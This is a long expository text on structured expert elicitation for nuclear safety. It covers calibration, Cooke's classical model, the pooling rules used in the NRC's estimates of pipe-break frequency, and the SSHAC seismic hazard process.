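Experts make the same mistake in their own fields. Ten specialists gave 5% and 95% quantiles for eight figures on the reliability of space systems and similar equipment. The true value should have fallen outside about 8 of the 80 ranges, but it fell outside 35. Physicists also underestimated the error in their estimates of the speed of light. Morgan notes that for more than two decades the error range around the recommended value excluded today's best measurement.

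Weather forecasters do much better. In 17,514 forecasts of rain and snow in Chicago, their probabilities almost exactly matched how often it rained or snowed. Forecasters make the same kind of judgment every day and soon learn whether they were right, while a specialist in core melts may never find out.

The NRC had decision analysts explain overconfidence to its panels and gave the members almanac questions for practice. They were about as overconfident as other groups, Winkler, Hora and Baca report. Nobody could check whether the practice improved their judgments about reactors, because those questions had no known answers. (Some organisers include questions from the expert's own field whose answers they know, called seed questions, for this purpose.)

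### The interview

At the first meeting, researchers and plant representatives presented evidence to the panels, often for several days. The experts then had one to four months to read, run calculations and find their own ways of breaking down the problems. When they met again, they explained their methods to one another but did not share their estimates, because people tend to shift theirs towards the group's. Each expert then usually met separately with two members of the project staff, one trained in elicitation and the other familiar with the technical subject.

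Morgan illustrates such an interview with a colleague who often drives to the airport. They agree to assume normal traffic, with no accidents or ice storms. Morgan asks for the longest the drive could take, and the colleague says 45 minutes. When Morgan asks whether it has ever taken longer, the colleague recalls a 60-minute drive that led to a missed flight and, after some thought, raises the maximum to 65. Morgan then asks for the minimum, which the colleague puts at 25 to 30 minutes, and for the probabilities of some times in between. The colleague gives a 98% chance of less than 60 minutes and a 65% chance of more than 40. Morgan plots the answers as a curve and asks for the best estimate last.

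The missed flight illustrates availability, the habit of judging how likely something is by how easily examples come to mind. The colleague had forgotten the most useful evidence until Morgan pressed for it.

The order of the questions is meant to prevent anchoring, which happens when people start from one number and adjust too little. The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman showed people a rigged wheel of fortune that stopped at 10 or 65, then asked them to estimate what percentage of United Nations members were African countries. The median estimate was 25% among people who saw 10 and 45% among those who saw 65. An expert's best estimate can anchor their range in the same way, so the usual advice is to ask for the low and high quantiles first.

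The evidence for this advice is mixed. In a 1975 experiment by Selvidge, people who gave the central quantiles first were better calibrated, meaning their stated probabilities more closely matched how often they were right. People may need a rough middle value before they can think about extremes. Pressing the expert, as Morgan did, could matter more than the order of the questions.

Asking experts for their reasons has better support. Koriat and colleagues found that listing reasons for and against an answer improved calibration, and that nearly all the benefit came from the reasons against. Morgan often brings a junior colleague who has just reviewed the research and can point out when an answer conflicts with a published result. Sometimes the expert has forgotten the result, but more often they know it and distrust the instrument used to obtain it, which later readers need to know. Written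 reasons also let analysts revise an old estimate when new evidence arrives, without reassembling the panel.

The NRC's staff turned each expert's answers into a probability curve and returned it to the expert, who could correct any misunderstandings. The staff then averaged the curves for each issue, weighting every expert equally.

### From the answers to a risk estimate

The two questions about containment show how the averages entered the risk calculation. In simplified form, a computer draws one value from the curve for the peak pressure and another from the curve for the building's strength. If the pressure exceeds the strength, the building fails in that run. The computer also draws values for the other uncertain quantities, calculates the plant's risk, and starts again with new draws. After many runs, the analysts have a range of risk estimates.

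The Commission acknowledged that this range was itself subjective, because so many of the inputs were. The range also omitted most of the uncertainty about what the radiation would do once it left the plant, because there was no time in the schedule to include it. The charts carried a warning to treat estimates at or below one in ten million per reactor-year with caution, because the analysis had left out some events.

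### What experts see of each other's answers

The NRC's experts heard each other's arguments but did not see each other's estimates. Other procedures differ in what experts share and when. In Delphi, experts answer separately, and a coordinator sends them an anonymous summary, often with reasons, before they answer again. The IDEA protocol (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate) adds a discussion between two rounds of private estimates. In the Sheffield Elicitation Framework (SHELF), the group agrees on one probability distribution, representing what an impartial observer might reasonably believe after hearing the discussion.

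| Procedure | What experts see, and when | Who produces the final answer |
|---|---|---|
| NUREG-1150 | Others' methods, before answering; not their numbers | Staff average the private answers |
| Delphi | An anonymous summary after each round | Staff combine the last round of private answers |
| IDEA | All first answers, usually without names, before a discussion | Staff combine the second private answers |
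| SHELF | All first answers, before a discussion | The group agrees on a curve |

All four methods begin with private work so that the first person to speak doesn't anchor everyone else's estimates. An expert who then sees the other answers may discover a mistake or missing evidence, but may also defer to a confident colleague. The risk of deference is greatest in SHELF because the group has to agree, although this requirement also makes the experts confront their disagreements. Delphi hides who said what, but this makes it harder for the experts to argue properly.

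It is unclear which method of obtaining a probability from a group of experts works best. *Reference Case Methods for Expert Elicitation in Health Care Decision Making* (Bojke, Soares and colleagues, 2021) reports an experiment in which participants learned from simulated medical data, so the researchers knew what the participants should believe. Participants who revised their answers after seeing a group summary were no more or less accurate than those who did not. Other comparisons have found Delphi groups more accurate than ordinary meetings and somewhat more accurate than a plain average of estimates from people who never communicated. The experiment may also have missed Delphi's main benefit, because a numerical summary does not show experts the evidence they have overlooked.

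The same is true of most other steps. Bojke and colleagues reviewed 16 sets of guidelines and found that almost all the choices organisers must make lacked empirical support. The guidelines agreed on six things:

- splitting quantities into simpler ones
- using five to ten experts
- making their roles clear
- trying out the questions first
- collecting reasons
- combining answers only afterwards

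The reviewers adopted these points as best practice because the guidelines agreed. That agreement is weak evidence if the guidelines' writers had read each other's work. In their own experiments, the reviewers found no difference in accuracy between asking for the value at a given probability and asking for the probability of a given range. The procedure is still useful because a written record lets an outsider find a bad assumption, even if nobody has shown that the procedure produces better numbers.

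### When elicitation replaces research

A careful procedure for questioning experts can also make it easier to avoid the research needed to answer the question. In the late 1980s the US Department of Energy was studying whether to bury nuclear waste for thousands of years at Yucca Mountain in Nevada. Staff at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission complained in 1989 that the department's plan relied too heavily on expert elicitation as a substitute for data and analysis. They later criticised how the department had questioned experts and used their answers in two of its studies. Two outside scientific bodies worried about bias and conflicts of interest. Critics also objected that the department relied almost entirely on its own scientists and contractors, with little or no outside review.

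The NRC's staff responded with guidance, *Branch Technical Position on the Use of Expert Elicitation* (NUREG-1563; Kotra, Lee and colleagues, 1996). It sets out nine steps much like those of NUREG-1150, except that experts must put their names to their judgments. Under this guidance, elicitation is not an acceptable substitute for analysis based on adequate data when the data are reasonably available or obtainable. For example, the department should drill a few more boreholes if they would show how easily water moves through the rock, but it may ask experts if drilling enough holes would ruin the site's ability to contain waste.

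The rule is less strict than it sounds, because Kotra and colleagues accepted prohibitive cost as a reason not to collect data and let the department consider its budget and schedule when deciding what was practical. The department was already planning to collect less data, partly out of necessity. It had to record why it had used judgment instead, so reviewers could challenge its reasons. The guidance was not binding, and following every step did not oblige the NRC to accept the result.

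*Use (and abuse) of expert elicitation in support of decision making* (Morgan, 2014) extends the argument to public policy. Elicitation can be valuable when officials must decide before the research could be finished. By Morgan's standards, they misuse it when they choose it over research to save money, accept words such as "likely" instead of numbers, or question people who have no basis for a prediction. An auditor can check the first two fairly easily. The third is harder because the people best able to judge whether anyone in a field can make such predictions are usually the ones who would sit on the panel. A record of their past predictions would be better evidence than their own judgment.

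## Scoring experts on questions with known answers

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission weighted its panel members equally, so an expert whose ranges usually missed the truth would have counted as much as one whose ranges were reliable. Roger Cooke, a mathematician at Delft University of Technology, proposed testing experts first. Besides the questions under study, the experts answer about ten seed questions from their own field, whose answers the organisers know or will soon know. Their scores on the seed questions determine how much weight each expert's estimates get. Cooke called this the classical model because the scoring resembles a classical statistical test.

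### The calibration score

For each seed question the expert gives 5%, 50% and 95% quantiles. These three values cut the scale into four intervals, and the expert is claiming that the truth will fall into them with probabilities p = (0.05, 0.45, 0.45, 0.05). After N questions, the organisers calculate s, the share of true answers in each interval, and measure how far s is from p:

I(s|p) = s₁ ln(s₁/p₁) + s₂ ln(s₂/p₂) + s₃ ln(s₃/p₃) + s₄ ln(s₄/p₄)

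I(s|p) is zero if the shares match exactly, and an empty interval adds nothing to it. If the expert's probabilities are right and the questions are independent, 2N·I(s|p) roughly follows a chi-square distribution with three degrees of freedom. The calibration score is the p-value, the chance that a perfectly calibrated expert would do at least this badly through bad luck.

Suppose two experts each answer ten seed questions.

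| | Below 5% quantile | 5% to 50% | 50% to 95% | Above 95% quantile | Statistic | Calibration score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious expert | 1 | 4 | 4 | 1 | 0.89 | 0.83 |
| Bold expert | 3 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 10.6 | 0.014 |

The bold expert's statistic is 20 × (0.3 ln 6 + 0.3 ln 0.667 + 0.2 ln 0.444 + 0.2 ln 4), or about 10.6. Half the true answers fell outside ranges that should have contained nine in ten, and a calibrated expert would do that badly only about once in 70 tests. The cautious expert's 0.83 is the highest score possible with ten questions, because a perfect match would need half an answer in each outer interval. An expert whose ranges contained all ten answers, five above the expert's medians and five below, would score only 0.55.

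### From scores to weights

An expert can be well calibrated and still useless, by giving very wide ranges. The information score therefore rewards narrow ones. For each question, the analyst takes the smallest range that contains every expert's quantiles and the true answer, and usually widens it by 10% at each end. If rₖ is the share of this range that lies in the expert's interval k, the score for the question is

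p₁ ln(p₁/r₁) + p₂ ln(p₂/r₂) + p₃ ln(p₃/r₃) + p₄ ln(p₄/r₄)

and the expert's information score is the average over all the questions. Suppose the range always runs from 0 to 100. The cautious expert gives quantiles of 20, 50 and 80 and scores 0.23, while the bold expert gives 40, 50 and 60 and scores 1.15. Anyone can earn a high information score by bluffing, so calibration has to matter more. In practice it does, because calibration scores within a panel often differ by factors of thousands and information scores by much less.

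An expert's weight is proportional to their calibration score multiplied by their information score, or is zero if their calibration score falls below a cut-off. The cautious expert gets 0.83 × 0.23 ≈ 0.19 and the bold one 0.014 × 1.15 ≈ 0.016, so their weights are 92% and 8% instead of half each. A cut-off between their calibration scores would give the bold expert no weight.

To choose the cut-off, the analyst tries different values, each of which leaves a different set of experts. For each value, the analyst averages the remaining experts' probability curves using their weights, then scores the average as if it were another expert. The analyst keeps the cut-off whose average scores best. In theory, the cut-off also ensures that experts who answer many questions can expect the most weight, in the long run, by stating what they really believe. Clemen (2008), in *Comment on Cooke's classical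 method*, asked whether they also have a reason to be honest on each separate question. Cooke's theorem does not show that they do, because it concerns averages over a large set of answers.

Many forecasting contests instead use the Brier score, which is based on the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if not). Nane and Cooke (2024), in *Scoring rules and performance, new analysis of expert judgment data*, criticize it using an example of two rain forecasters. Both spread their forecasts evenly from 5% to 95% over 1,000 days. One is perfectly calibrated. For the other, it rains on 1% of the days given a chance below 50% and on 99% of the rest. The badly calibrated forecaster gets the better Brier score, 0.18 against 0.34 (lower is better). That forecaster is more useful to someone planning a picnic, because the forecasts separate wet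 days from dry ones almost perfectly, but a risk analyst who puts the stated probabilities into a fault tree needs them to be well calibrated.

### The Delft database

*TU Delft expert judgment data base* (Cooke and Goossens, 2008) covers 45 panels that used the method, with 521 experts and 67,001 elicited distributions. The subjects included radiation, volcanoes, dams and banking. In 27 panels, the performance-weighted pool had a better combined score (calibration × information) than both the equal-weight pool and the best single expert. In 15 others, the best expert received all the weight, so the performance-weighted pool was identical to that expert's estimates. The equal-weight pool had the best score in one panel and the best expert did in two.

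Most of the experts were poorly calibrated. In *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model*, Calleo (2026) rescored 453 experts from 45 of these studies, and three quarters had calibration scores below 0.05. Weighting experts by performance could therefore improve the combined estimates considerably.

However, the 2008 comparison favoured Cooke's method. *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022) objects that it judged the weights using the same formula and seed questions that had produced them. A fair test would use new questions, ideally the target questions. The answers to those seldom become known, so researchers calculate the weights from some of the seed questions and test them on the others.

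### Tests on fresh questions

Clemen left out one seed question at a time, recalculated the weights from the rest and used them to predict the missing answer. Performance weights beat equal weights in 9 of 14 panels. If each method were equally likely to win, performance weights would win at least that many panels about one time in five.

Cooke (2008), in *Response to discussants*, replied that this test is biased because when Clemen leaves out a question that an expert answered badly, that expert's weight goes up for that question. Colson and Cooke (2017), in *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*, illustrate the problem with a coin. One expert puts the chance of heads at 80% and another at 20%. After five heads and five tails they have equal weights, so their pool gives heads 50%. If one of the tails is left out, heads lead by five to four, and the first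 expert gets four times the weight of the second. The pool then gives only 32% to tails, the result it is being tested on. The same happens with every toss, so over ten tosses the pool looks nearly 90 times worse than it should.

Cooke instead split the seed questions in half in 13 panels and used each half to predict the other. Performance weights did better in 20 of the 26 comparisons. Chance would produce 20 or more such results about one time in 200. (Cooke's figure of 0.0012 is the chance of more than 20.) Even one in 200 makes the evidence look stronger than it is, because each panel supplied two comparisons with the same experts. Lin and Cheng, who left out one question at a time as Clemen had, found a significant advantage for performance weights across 28 panels, but no significant advantage when they extended the analysis to 40.

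Colson and Cooke then examined 33 newer panels. They calculated weights from 80% of the seed questions, tested them on the remaining 20%, and averaged the results over every possible split. Performance weights scored higher than equal weights in 26 of the 33 panels, a result that would occur by chance less than once in 1,000 times. The performance pool's combined score was typically 3.4 times that of the equal-weight pool on the questions used to set the weights, but only 1.4 times as high on the remaining questions.

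The performance pool's remaining advantage came from narrower ranges. On fresh questions, its information score was about double that of the equal-weight pool, but its calibration score was only about three quarters as high. Colson and Cooke consider this a small loss, because calibration scores in one panel often differ ten-thousandfold. The loss still matters to a regulator worried about extreme outcomes, because a range that is too narrow leaves them out.

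Performance weighting also helps when the user wants a single best estimate. *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting* (Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi, 2020) compared the errors of several methods with the error from averaging the experts' medians. The median of the performance-weighted pool was a 65% improvement, and the median of the equal-weight pool was a 46% improvement. Much of the gain therefore came from combining whole distributions, which requires no seed questions. In the 2019 preprint by Cooke and colleagues, the improvements were 58% and 29% respectively, which suggests that the size of the benefit depends on details of the analysis.

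Cooke co-wrote most of these favourable tests, but the critics have not shown that performance weights do worse than equal ones. Performance weighting probably gives moderately better estimates of ordinary quantities. It also takes more effort. Most of the Delft studies took one to three months of work, partly because good seed questions are hard to find.

### Too few questions, and questions that move together

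Ten seed questions can identify only large differences between experts. Cooke (2013), in *Validating Expert Judgment with the Classical Model*, simulated an expert whose 90% ranges contain the true value 60% of the time. On ten questions, this expert had a 14% chance of outscoring a perfectly calibrated one. If the ranges contain the true value 80% of the time, it takes about 90 studies of ten questions each to reliably distinguish the expert from a perfectly calibrated one.

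Seed questions may also provide less information when their answers are connected. One panel on political violence had 21 seed questions, eight of which asked for the number of terrorist attacks in 2016 in different regions. An expert who failed to foresee a single worldwide surge could have been wrong on all eight. Calleo estimates that in three panels of this kind, 18 to 21 questions carried as much information as 11 to 13 independent ones, though the estimate depends on how one models the connection. In simulations with 20 strongly connected questions, a quarter of perfectly calibrated experts scored below 0.05, when only about one in twenty should. Correcting for the connection made the scores fairer but did not improve the pool's predictions.

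### When nobody has seen the target event

Seed questions are about things people have measured, such as office rents or the spread of a pollutant, but the target may be an accident with a chance of one in a million. It is unclear whether experts who do well on seed questions are also better at estimating such a small probability.

Cooke and Goossens argue that a real expert problem always has relevant measurements. Nobody consults experts about the speed of light, because physicists have measured it, or about the wishes of a god, because nobody has the expertise. The toxicity of a chemical to humans is in between. Nobody will test it on people, but there are measurements in animals, which organisers can turn into seed questions.

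This argument is partly a matter of definition. If a problem has no relevant measurements, Cooke and Goossens can answer that it isn't an expert problem. They accept that analysts without seed questions should therefore settle for surveying the range of expert opinion or giving each interest group an equal say.

It is harder to decide how relevant the measurements have to be. In a Dutch study of dike failure, experts estimated how much predicted water levels would differ from measured ones when the water was more than 3.5 metres above its baseline. The seed questions were about the same difference at about 2 metres. That is a modest extrapolation, although a model can fail at heights nobody has observed. A study of space debris was less successful. Its seed questions were about how many tracked pieces had entered orbit in particular years, and the experts turned out not to know the yearly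 figures.

For a core meltdown in a reactor design that has never operated, there are plenty of possible seed questions, such as how often a type of valve sticks or at what pressure a test vessel leaks. It would be reasonable to give less weight to experts who do badly on these, but doing well only shows that an expert knows the parts. Past assessments went wrong over shared causes of failure and missing accident paths, and a question about valves can't show whether an expert would have thought of a cable fire. Cooke's claim therefore holds for the components of the accident, but the seed questions don't test the model that connects them.

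Another limitation is that seed questions test an expert's calibration at 5% but not at 0.1%. Alpert and Raiffa's students were badly overconfident about quantiles that extreme.

### Telling one in 100 from one in 1,000

Organisers could try to close this gap by scoring experts directly on rare events. Suppose two forecasters estimate the probabilities of the same independent events. One always says 1 in 100, the other always says 1 in 1,000, and one of them is right. The probability that none of the first ten events happens is 0.99¹⁰, or about 90%, according to the first forecaster, and about 99% according to the second. If none happens, someone who initially thought each forecaster equally likely to be right should now give the second only about a 52% chance of being right.

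The organisers could choose the 1-in-1,000 forecaster if no event happens and the 1-in-100 forecaster otherwise. With 299 questions, this rule has a 5% chance of picking the wrong forecaster if the true probability is 1 in 100, and a 26% chance if it is 1 in 1,000. Allowing a few events before rejecting the 1-in-1,000 forecaster reduces the second error, but the organisers then need more questions to keep the first at 5%.

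| Questions | Choose the 1-in-1,000 forecaster if there are | Chance of error if the truth is 1 in 100 | Chance of error if the truth is 1 in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 299 | No events | 5% | 26% |
| 473 | At most 1 event | 5% | 8% |
| 628 | At most 2 events | 5% | 3% |

It takes 628 resolved questions to tell a probability of one in 100 from one in 1,000 with at most a 5% chance of mistaking either for the other. Telling one in 100,000 from one in a million takes about 630,000. If each question were whether a particular reactor would melt down in a particular year, the world's 440 power reactors would need about 1,400 years to supply that many. The questions would also not be fully independent, since a single event can damage several reactors, as when one tsunami led to three meltdowns at Fukushima.

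The Brier score does not solve this problem. Each time the event fails to happen, the squared error is 0.0001 for the forecaster who said 1 in 100 and 0.000001 for the one who said 1 in 1,000. A forecaster who said zero would score better than both until the event first happened.

Asking for a range of possible frequencies, as Kaplan and Garrick did, doesn't help either, because checking even one range would require the same very long record.

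Organisers can instead score experts on questions about the more common failures that lead to the accident, since hundreds of answers may exist, and use a fault tree to combine the experts' estimates. However, the scores do not measure the accuracy of the tree itself.

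## Combining experts who disagree

Suppose three engineers estimate the chance that a large pipe in a reactor will break in a given year. One says 1 in 1,000, another 1 in 100,000 and the third 1 in 10 million. The analyst needs one number for the fault tree and has no test scores to justify trusting one engineer over another. Pooling means using a mathematical rule to combine several experts' probabilities into one. The choice of rule can affect the result more than the engineers' estimates do.

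The arithmetic mean is the ordinary average:

(0.001 + 0.00001 + 0.0000001) ÷ 3 ≈ 0.00034, or about 1 in 3,000

For the geometric mean, the analyst multiplies the three numbers together and takes the cube root:

(0.001 × 0.00001 × 0.0000001)^(1/3) = 0.00001, or 1 in 100,000

The two means differ by a factor of 34. In a country with 100 such reactors, the arithmetic mean implies a break about every 30 years and the geometric mean a break every 1,000 years.

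### When each average makes sense

The arithmetic mean suits an analyst who thinks that one of the engineers is right but doesn't know which. Each then has a one-in-three chance of being right, and the probability of a break is the average over the three possibilities. The highest estimate dominates the mean, which would still be 1 in 3,000 even if the other two engineers changed their answers to zero. That is reasonable for someone planning for losses, because most of the expected breaks come from the possibility that the pessimist is right. But if the pessimist has misunderstood the question, most of the panel's estimate comes from that mistake.

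The geometric mean suits a different case, where all three engineers are estimating the same quantity and each is off by some factor, as likely too high as too low. If their errors are independent, multiplying the estimates partly cancels them. Compared with the arithmetic mean, the geometric mean gives the pessimist less influence and an extreme optimist more. If the third engineer said 1 in 10 billion instead of 1 in 10 million, the geometric mean would fall tenfold, to 1 in a million, while the arithmetic mean would barely change. A single estimate of zero would make the geometric mean zero.

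Brothers (2005), in *Review for the Nuclear Regulatory Commission of the Draft NUREG Report*, considered a panel in which five experts give answers close to 1 in a million and a sixth says 1 in 10,000. The arithmetic mean is about 1 in 57,000 and the geometric mean about 1 in 440,000. Brothers preferred the geometric mean because it stays closer to the majority, and noted that it would save needless expense if the sixth expert was wrong. But the sixth expert could well be right, since they may be the only one who has seen a new kind of crack.

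Brothers also pointed out that when the outlier is low, the arithmetic mean stays closer to the majority. This is true, but an analyst who follows the advice has to look at the answers before choosing the rule, which makes it easy to pick the rule that gives the result they want.

Both averages always fall between the lowest and highest estimates, but the best combined estimate can lie outside that range. Suppose the chance of rain is 50% before anyone looks at the evidence, and ten forecasters with independent evidence each raise it to 55%. Someone who combined all their evidence would put the chance close to 90%. Averaging makes more sense for pipe specialists because they have mostly studied the same few cracks, although they may also share the same mistakes.

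### Pooling the ranges as well

Experts usually give quantiles rather than a single number. Suppose each engineer's 5% quantile is a tenth of their median and their 95% quantile is ten times their median. The analyst can average each quantile separately or average the engineers' whole probability curves, which produces a mixture distribution. A computer can build this mixture by repeatedly picking an engineer at random and drawing a value from that engineer's curve. The table assumes that each engineer's uncertainty follows a bell curve on a scale of powers of ten.

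| Pooling rule | 5% quantile | Median | 95% quantile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geometric mean of each quantile | 1 in 1 million | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| Arithmetic mean of each quantile | 1 in 30,000 | 1 in 3,000 | 1 in 300 |
| Mixture distribution | 1 in 43 million | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 230 |

The geometric range runs from 1 in a million to 1 in 10,000, so it leaves out the best estimates of two of the three engineers. It describes how unsure a typical engineer is, but not how much the engineers disagree. The mixture includes both, which makes it the better default for a safety decision. But the pessimist still dominates its mean, which is about 1 in 1,100, so a regulator who uses only the mean has the same problem as with the arithmetic average.

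### How often do reactor pipes break?

The NRC faced this choice in a study that could have changed its rules for emergency cooling. The rules required the cooling system to cope with a complete rupture of the largest pipe in the reactor's cooling circuit, with water pouring from both ends. Engineers thought such a break extremely unlikely, and preparing for it used money and attention that might have prevented more likely accidents. In 2003 the Commission told its staff to consider basing the requirement on a smaller break. According to the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards' *Estimating Loss-of-Coolant Accident Frequencies Through the Elicitation Process* (2004), one candidate was the break size with a mean frequency of one in 100,000 reactor-years.

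Nobody could find that size from the records, because no medium or large break had ever happened. NRC's 2008 report *Estimating Loss-of-Coolant Accident (LOCA) Frequencies Through the Elicitation Process* (NUREG-1829) describes how earlier analysts had made estimates without such records. In 1975 Rasmussen's team had fewer than 200 reactor-years of experience, so they used failure rates from oil and gas pipelines. A 1999 study counted leaks in reactor pipes and multiplied by the chance that a leak becomes a break. Its estimate for large breaks in pressurised-water reactors, the most common type, was about 80 times lower than the 1975 one.

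However, some kinds of damage can burst a pipe that has never leaked. One of them, corrosion by fast-flowing water, ruptured an 18-inch pipe at the Surry plant in 1986. Estimates based on old records can also be too low or too high. When a form of cracking spread through boiling-water reactors around 1980, inspectors found cracks at roughly ten times the earlier rate for about four years, until repairs and other measures brought the rate below its old level.

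The alternative was to calculate how cracks start and grow, but the results depended heavily on the assumptions. In one comparison, the calculated chance that a cracked pipe would break changed by a factor of up to 100,000 depending on whether the crack was assumed to be in tough steel or weaker weld metal. Either assumption could be realistic for a particular joint.

### Twelve panelists and their ratios

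The NRC's staff therefore turned to expert elicitation. They started with 55 candidates, approached 25 and chose 12, all with at least 25 years of relevant experience. The panel included people from reactor companies, consultancies, a national laboratory, and nuclear safety organisations in Sweden and Germany.

Hardly anyone can intuitively distinguish one in a million from one in 100 million, so the staff mostly asked for ratios. Four panelists first estimated break frequencies for a few well-defined "base cases", such as a 12-inch pipe of a certain steel with a certain kind of cracking. Two worked from operating records and two from fracture models. Each panelist could then say, for example, that another pipe was three times as likely to break as the base-case pipe, and give 5% and 95% quantiles for that ratio. Panelists who disliked the base cases could use their own starting points.

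In practice questions about illness among American men, 61% of the ranges for disease rates and about 72% of the ranges for ratios contained the true value, when both figures should have been 90%. This gives some support for using ratios, although the ratio questions may just have been easier.

The staff corrected for overconfidence by widening the ranges of panelists who had given relatively narrow ones. They also tried widening everyone's, but rejected this because it could produce "large, unsupportable increases" in the estimates. That is an odd reason, since nobody knew what the right estimates were. Brothers worried that specialists who answer questions about ratios in their own field may not need correcting at all. Some correction was probably sensible, given how often specialists in other fields have missed the truth, but the staff could only guess how large it should be.

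For each panelist, the staff combined the answers into a total break frequency for each type of reactor. They then took the geometric mean across the panel, separately for the median, the mean and the two outer quantiles. These were the results for pressurised-water reactors at the time of the study:

| Opening at least this wide | Median, per reactor-year | Mean, per reactor-year |
|---|---|---|
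| ½ inch | 1 in 260 | 1 in 140 |
| 1⅝ inches | 1 in 7,100 | 1 in 1,600 |
| 3 inches | 1 in 290,000 | 1 in 63,000 |
| 7 inches | 1 in 3.2 million | 1 in 630,000 |
| 14 inches | 1 in 83 million | 1 in 5 million |
| 31 inches | 1 in 830 million | 1 in 34 million |

For the largest break, the median is 1.2 in a billion per year and the mean 2.9 in 100 million, or 24 times as high. The mean is so much higher because the panelists thought the frequency might be far above their best guess, and could not be equally far below it in absolute terms. (Each "mean" in the table is itself a geometric mean of the panelists' means, so it is lower than the mean of a mixture would be.)

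The panelists largely agreed about the engineering. Nearly all of them expected breaks to start at welds, for instance, and most thought a complete break in a small pipe was more likely than a hole of the same size in a large one. Their numerical estimates differed, however, and differed more for larger breaks. The staff calculated 95% confidence bounds to show this disagreement, and the bounds spanned up to a factor of 1,000.

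The estimates also apply only to an average plant in normal operation, and they exclude earthquakes, falling cranes and deliberate rule violations. The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards noted that several panelists said a poor safety culture could raise the frequency at a single plant tenfold or more.

### The choice that changed the answer most

The NRC's analysts varied their assumptions about the shape of the curves, the links between different pipes, and the correction for overconfidence, but the rule for pooling the experts' estimates mattered more than any of these. Arithmetic averaging and mixture distributions could both give much higher means and 95% quantiles than geometric averaging did.

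The choice of pooling rule could have affected the design requirement. With the means in the table, the size of break that happens once in 100,000 reactor-years is between 3 and 7 inches. If another rule had raised every mean tenfold, it would have been between 7 and 14 inches.

The NRC defended the geometric mean by citing evidence that a value near the middle of a group's guesses is often surprisingly accurate, even when the individuals know little. Much of this evidence comes from almanac questions. The analysts applied it to pipes by arguing that the panelists were in a similar position, because they had to extrapolate far beyond what they knew and had "no specific, direct expertise" in the frequencies they were estimating. But the twelve panelists were chosen for their expertise. If the analysts were right, that is a reason to doubt that anyone should have asked the panel, at least about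 the largest breaks. The argument also holds only if the panel as a whole did not lean too high or too low, which the practice questions could not establish for pipes.

The advisory committee had already objected to the draft in 2004. Earlier nuclear studies had averaged the experts' whole probability distributions arithmetically. The new study departed from that practice and did not recommend any one set of results. The committee thought this placed an "extraordinary burden" on users, most of whom knew little about pooling.

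In the final version, the analysts called the geometric results a reasonable representation of what the panel knew, but they still recommended no single set of numbers for every use because, they said, users were best placed to judge what suited their purpose. They had a point, since someone estimating the expected number of accidents needs a different figure from someone who wants to know what a typical specialist thinks, but they could have said which figure suited which purpose.

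The NRC's staff considered the whole set of alternative calculations, not just the geometric results, when they chose break sizes for the proposed rule, known as 50.46a. The agency discontinued that rulemaking in 2016.

### Checking the panel against small breaks

Small breaks have happened often enough to check the panel's estimates against the records. For boiling-water reactors, the records up to 2006 gave 5.5 small breaks per 10,000 reactor-years, and the panel's mean was 6.5. For pressurised-water reactors, the records gave 36 and the panel 73. Most of these recorded breaks were in the thin tubes of the steam generators, where the records gave 32 and the panel a similar 37. For all other small breaks, the panel's figure was 19, about five times the recorded 4. The analysts attributed this gap to the panelists' concern about a newer form of cracking that the records did not yet fully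 reflect.

The close matches are weaker evidence of the panel's accuracy than they seem, because many panelists had already seen much of the data that the analysts later compared their answers with. These panelists had started from the base cases built on operating experience, and the panel generally agreed that such experience was the best guide to small breaks. The comparison does show that the long chain of ratios and multiplications had not distorted the result. Where the panelists departed from the records, the records can't show whether they were right to. The comparison also doesn't test the estimate for a 31-inch break, which is roughly a million times rarer than a small one.

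### Representing a whole field

In the 1980s, Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory and the Electric Power Research Institute, an industry body, each used experts to estimate how often strong earthquake shaking would hit nuclear plants in the eastern United States. At most sites their mean estimates differed significantly, though their medians were much closer. A few high estimates can produce this pattern, since they raise a mean far more than a median.

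The NRC, the Department of Energy and the institute then set up the Senior Seismic Hazard Analysis Committee (SSHAC). *Recommendations for Probabilistic Seismic Hazard Analysis* (Budnitz, Apostolakis and colleagues, 1997) concluded that such disagreements came mainly from how the studies used experts, rather than from the earth science. Budnitz and colleagues proposed that a study represent the "center, the body, and the range" of the interpretations that informed specialists would hold if they had all studied the site. They treated the panel as a sample of the field and compared the person in charge to a pollster, a comparison that Morgan would reject.

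The process has four levels. At the simplest, one analyst reviews the literature and estimates the spread of opinion. At the most elaborate, a facilitator convenes a panel that hears and questions advocates of competing theories. Each panelist gives a personal assessment, then separately estimates the spread of opinion across the whole field. The facilitator hopes that equal weights will be fair by this stage. If equal weights would misrepresent the field, for instance because one panelist still holds a view that hardly anyone else finds credible, the facilitator can reduce that panelist's weight. Other specialists review the work throughout.

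The current version of the method, in NRC's *Updated Implementation Guidelines for SSHAC Hazard Studies* (2018), has moved away from polling experts. It now aims to represent the centre (the best estimate), body (the shape of the distribution around it) and range (the limits) of all "technically defensible interpretations". A team examines the available data and models, builds its own model from them, and leaves out any interpretation it considers indefensible, however many people hold it. After the Fukushima accident, American nuclear plant owners reassessed their earthquake hazards using the third of the method's four levels of study.

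### Accuracy or representation

Cooke's performance weights are meant to reward accuracy, and they can give all the weight to one person. If the engineer who said 1 in 10 million had scored best, the pooled estimate might be 1 in 10 million. A SSHAC team would ask all three experts for their reasons and, if it found each position defensible, would keep the full range from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10 million. Cooke would object that this gives influence to people who may be bad at judging probabilities, while the SSHAC team would worry that the regulator might not learn of a serious scientific dispute from Cooke's result.

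Cooke's method has the advantage that researchers can test its weights on questions that weren't used to set them. The NRC accepts that no quantitative test can prove that a SSHAC study has captured the right range, so confidence in the result comes from following the procedure and satisfying the reviewers. The reviewers can notice that the team ignored a published theory, but they are less likely to notice that the whole field is wrong.

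Seed questions can't settle which theory applies to an earthquake that might happen once in 10,000 years. Something like the SSHAC process makes more sense when experts hold competing theories.

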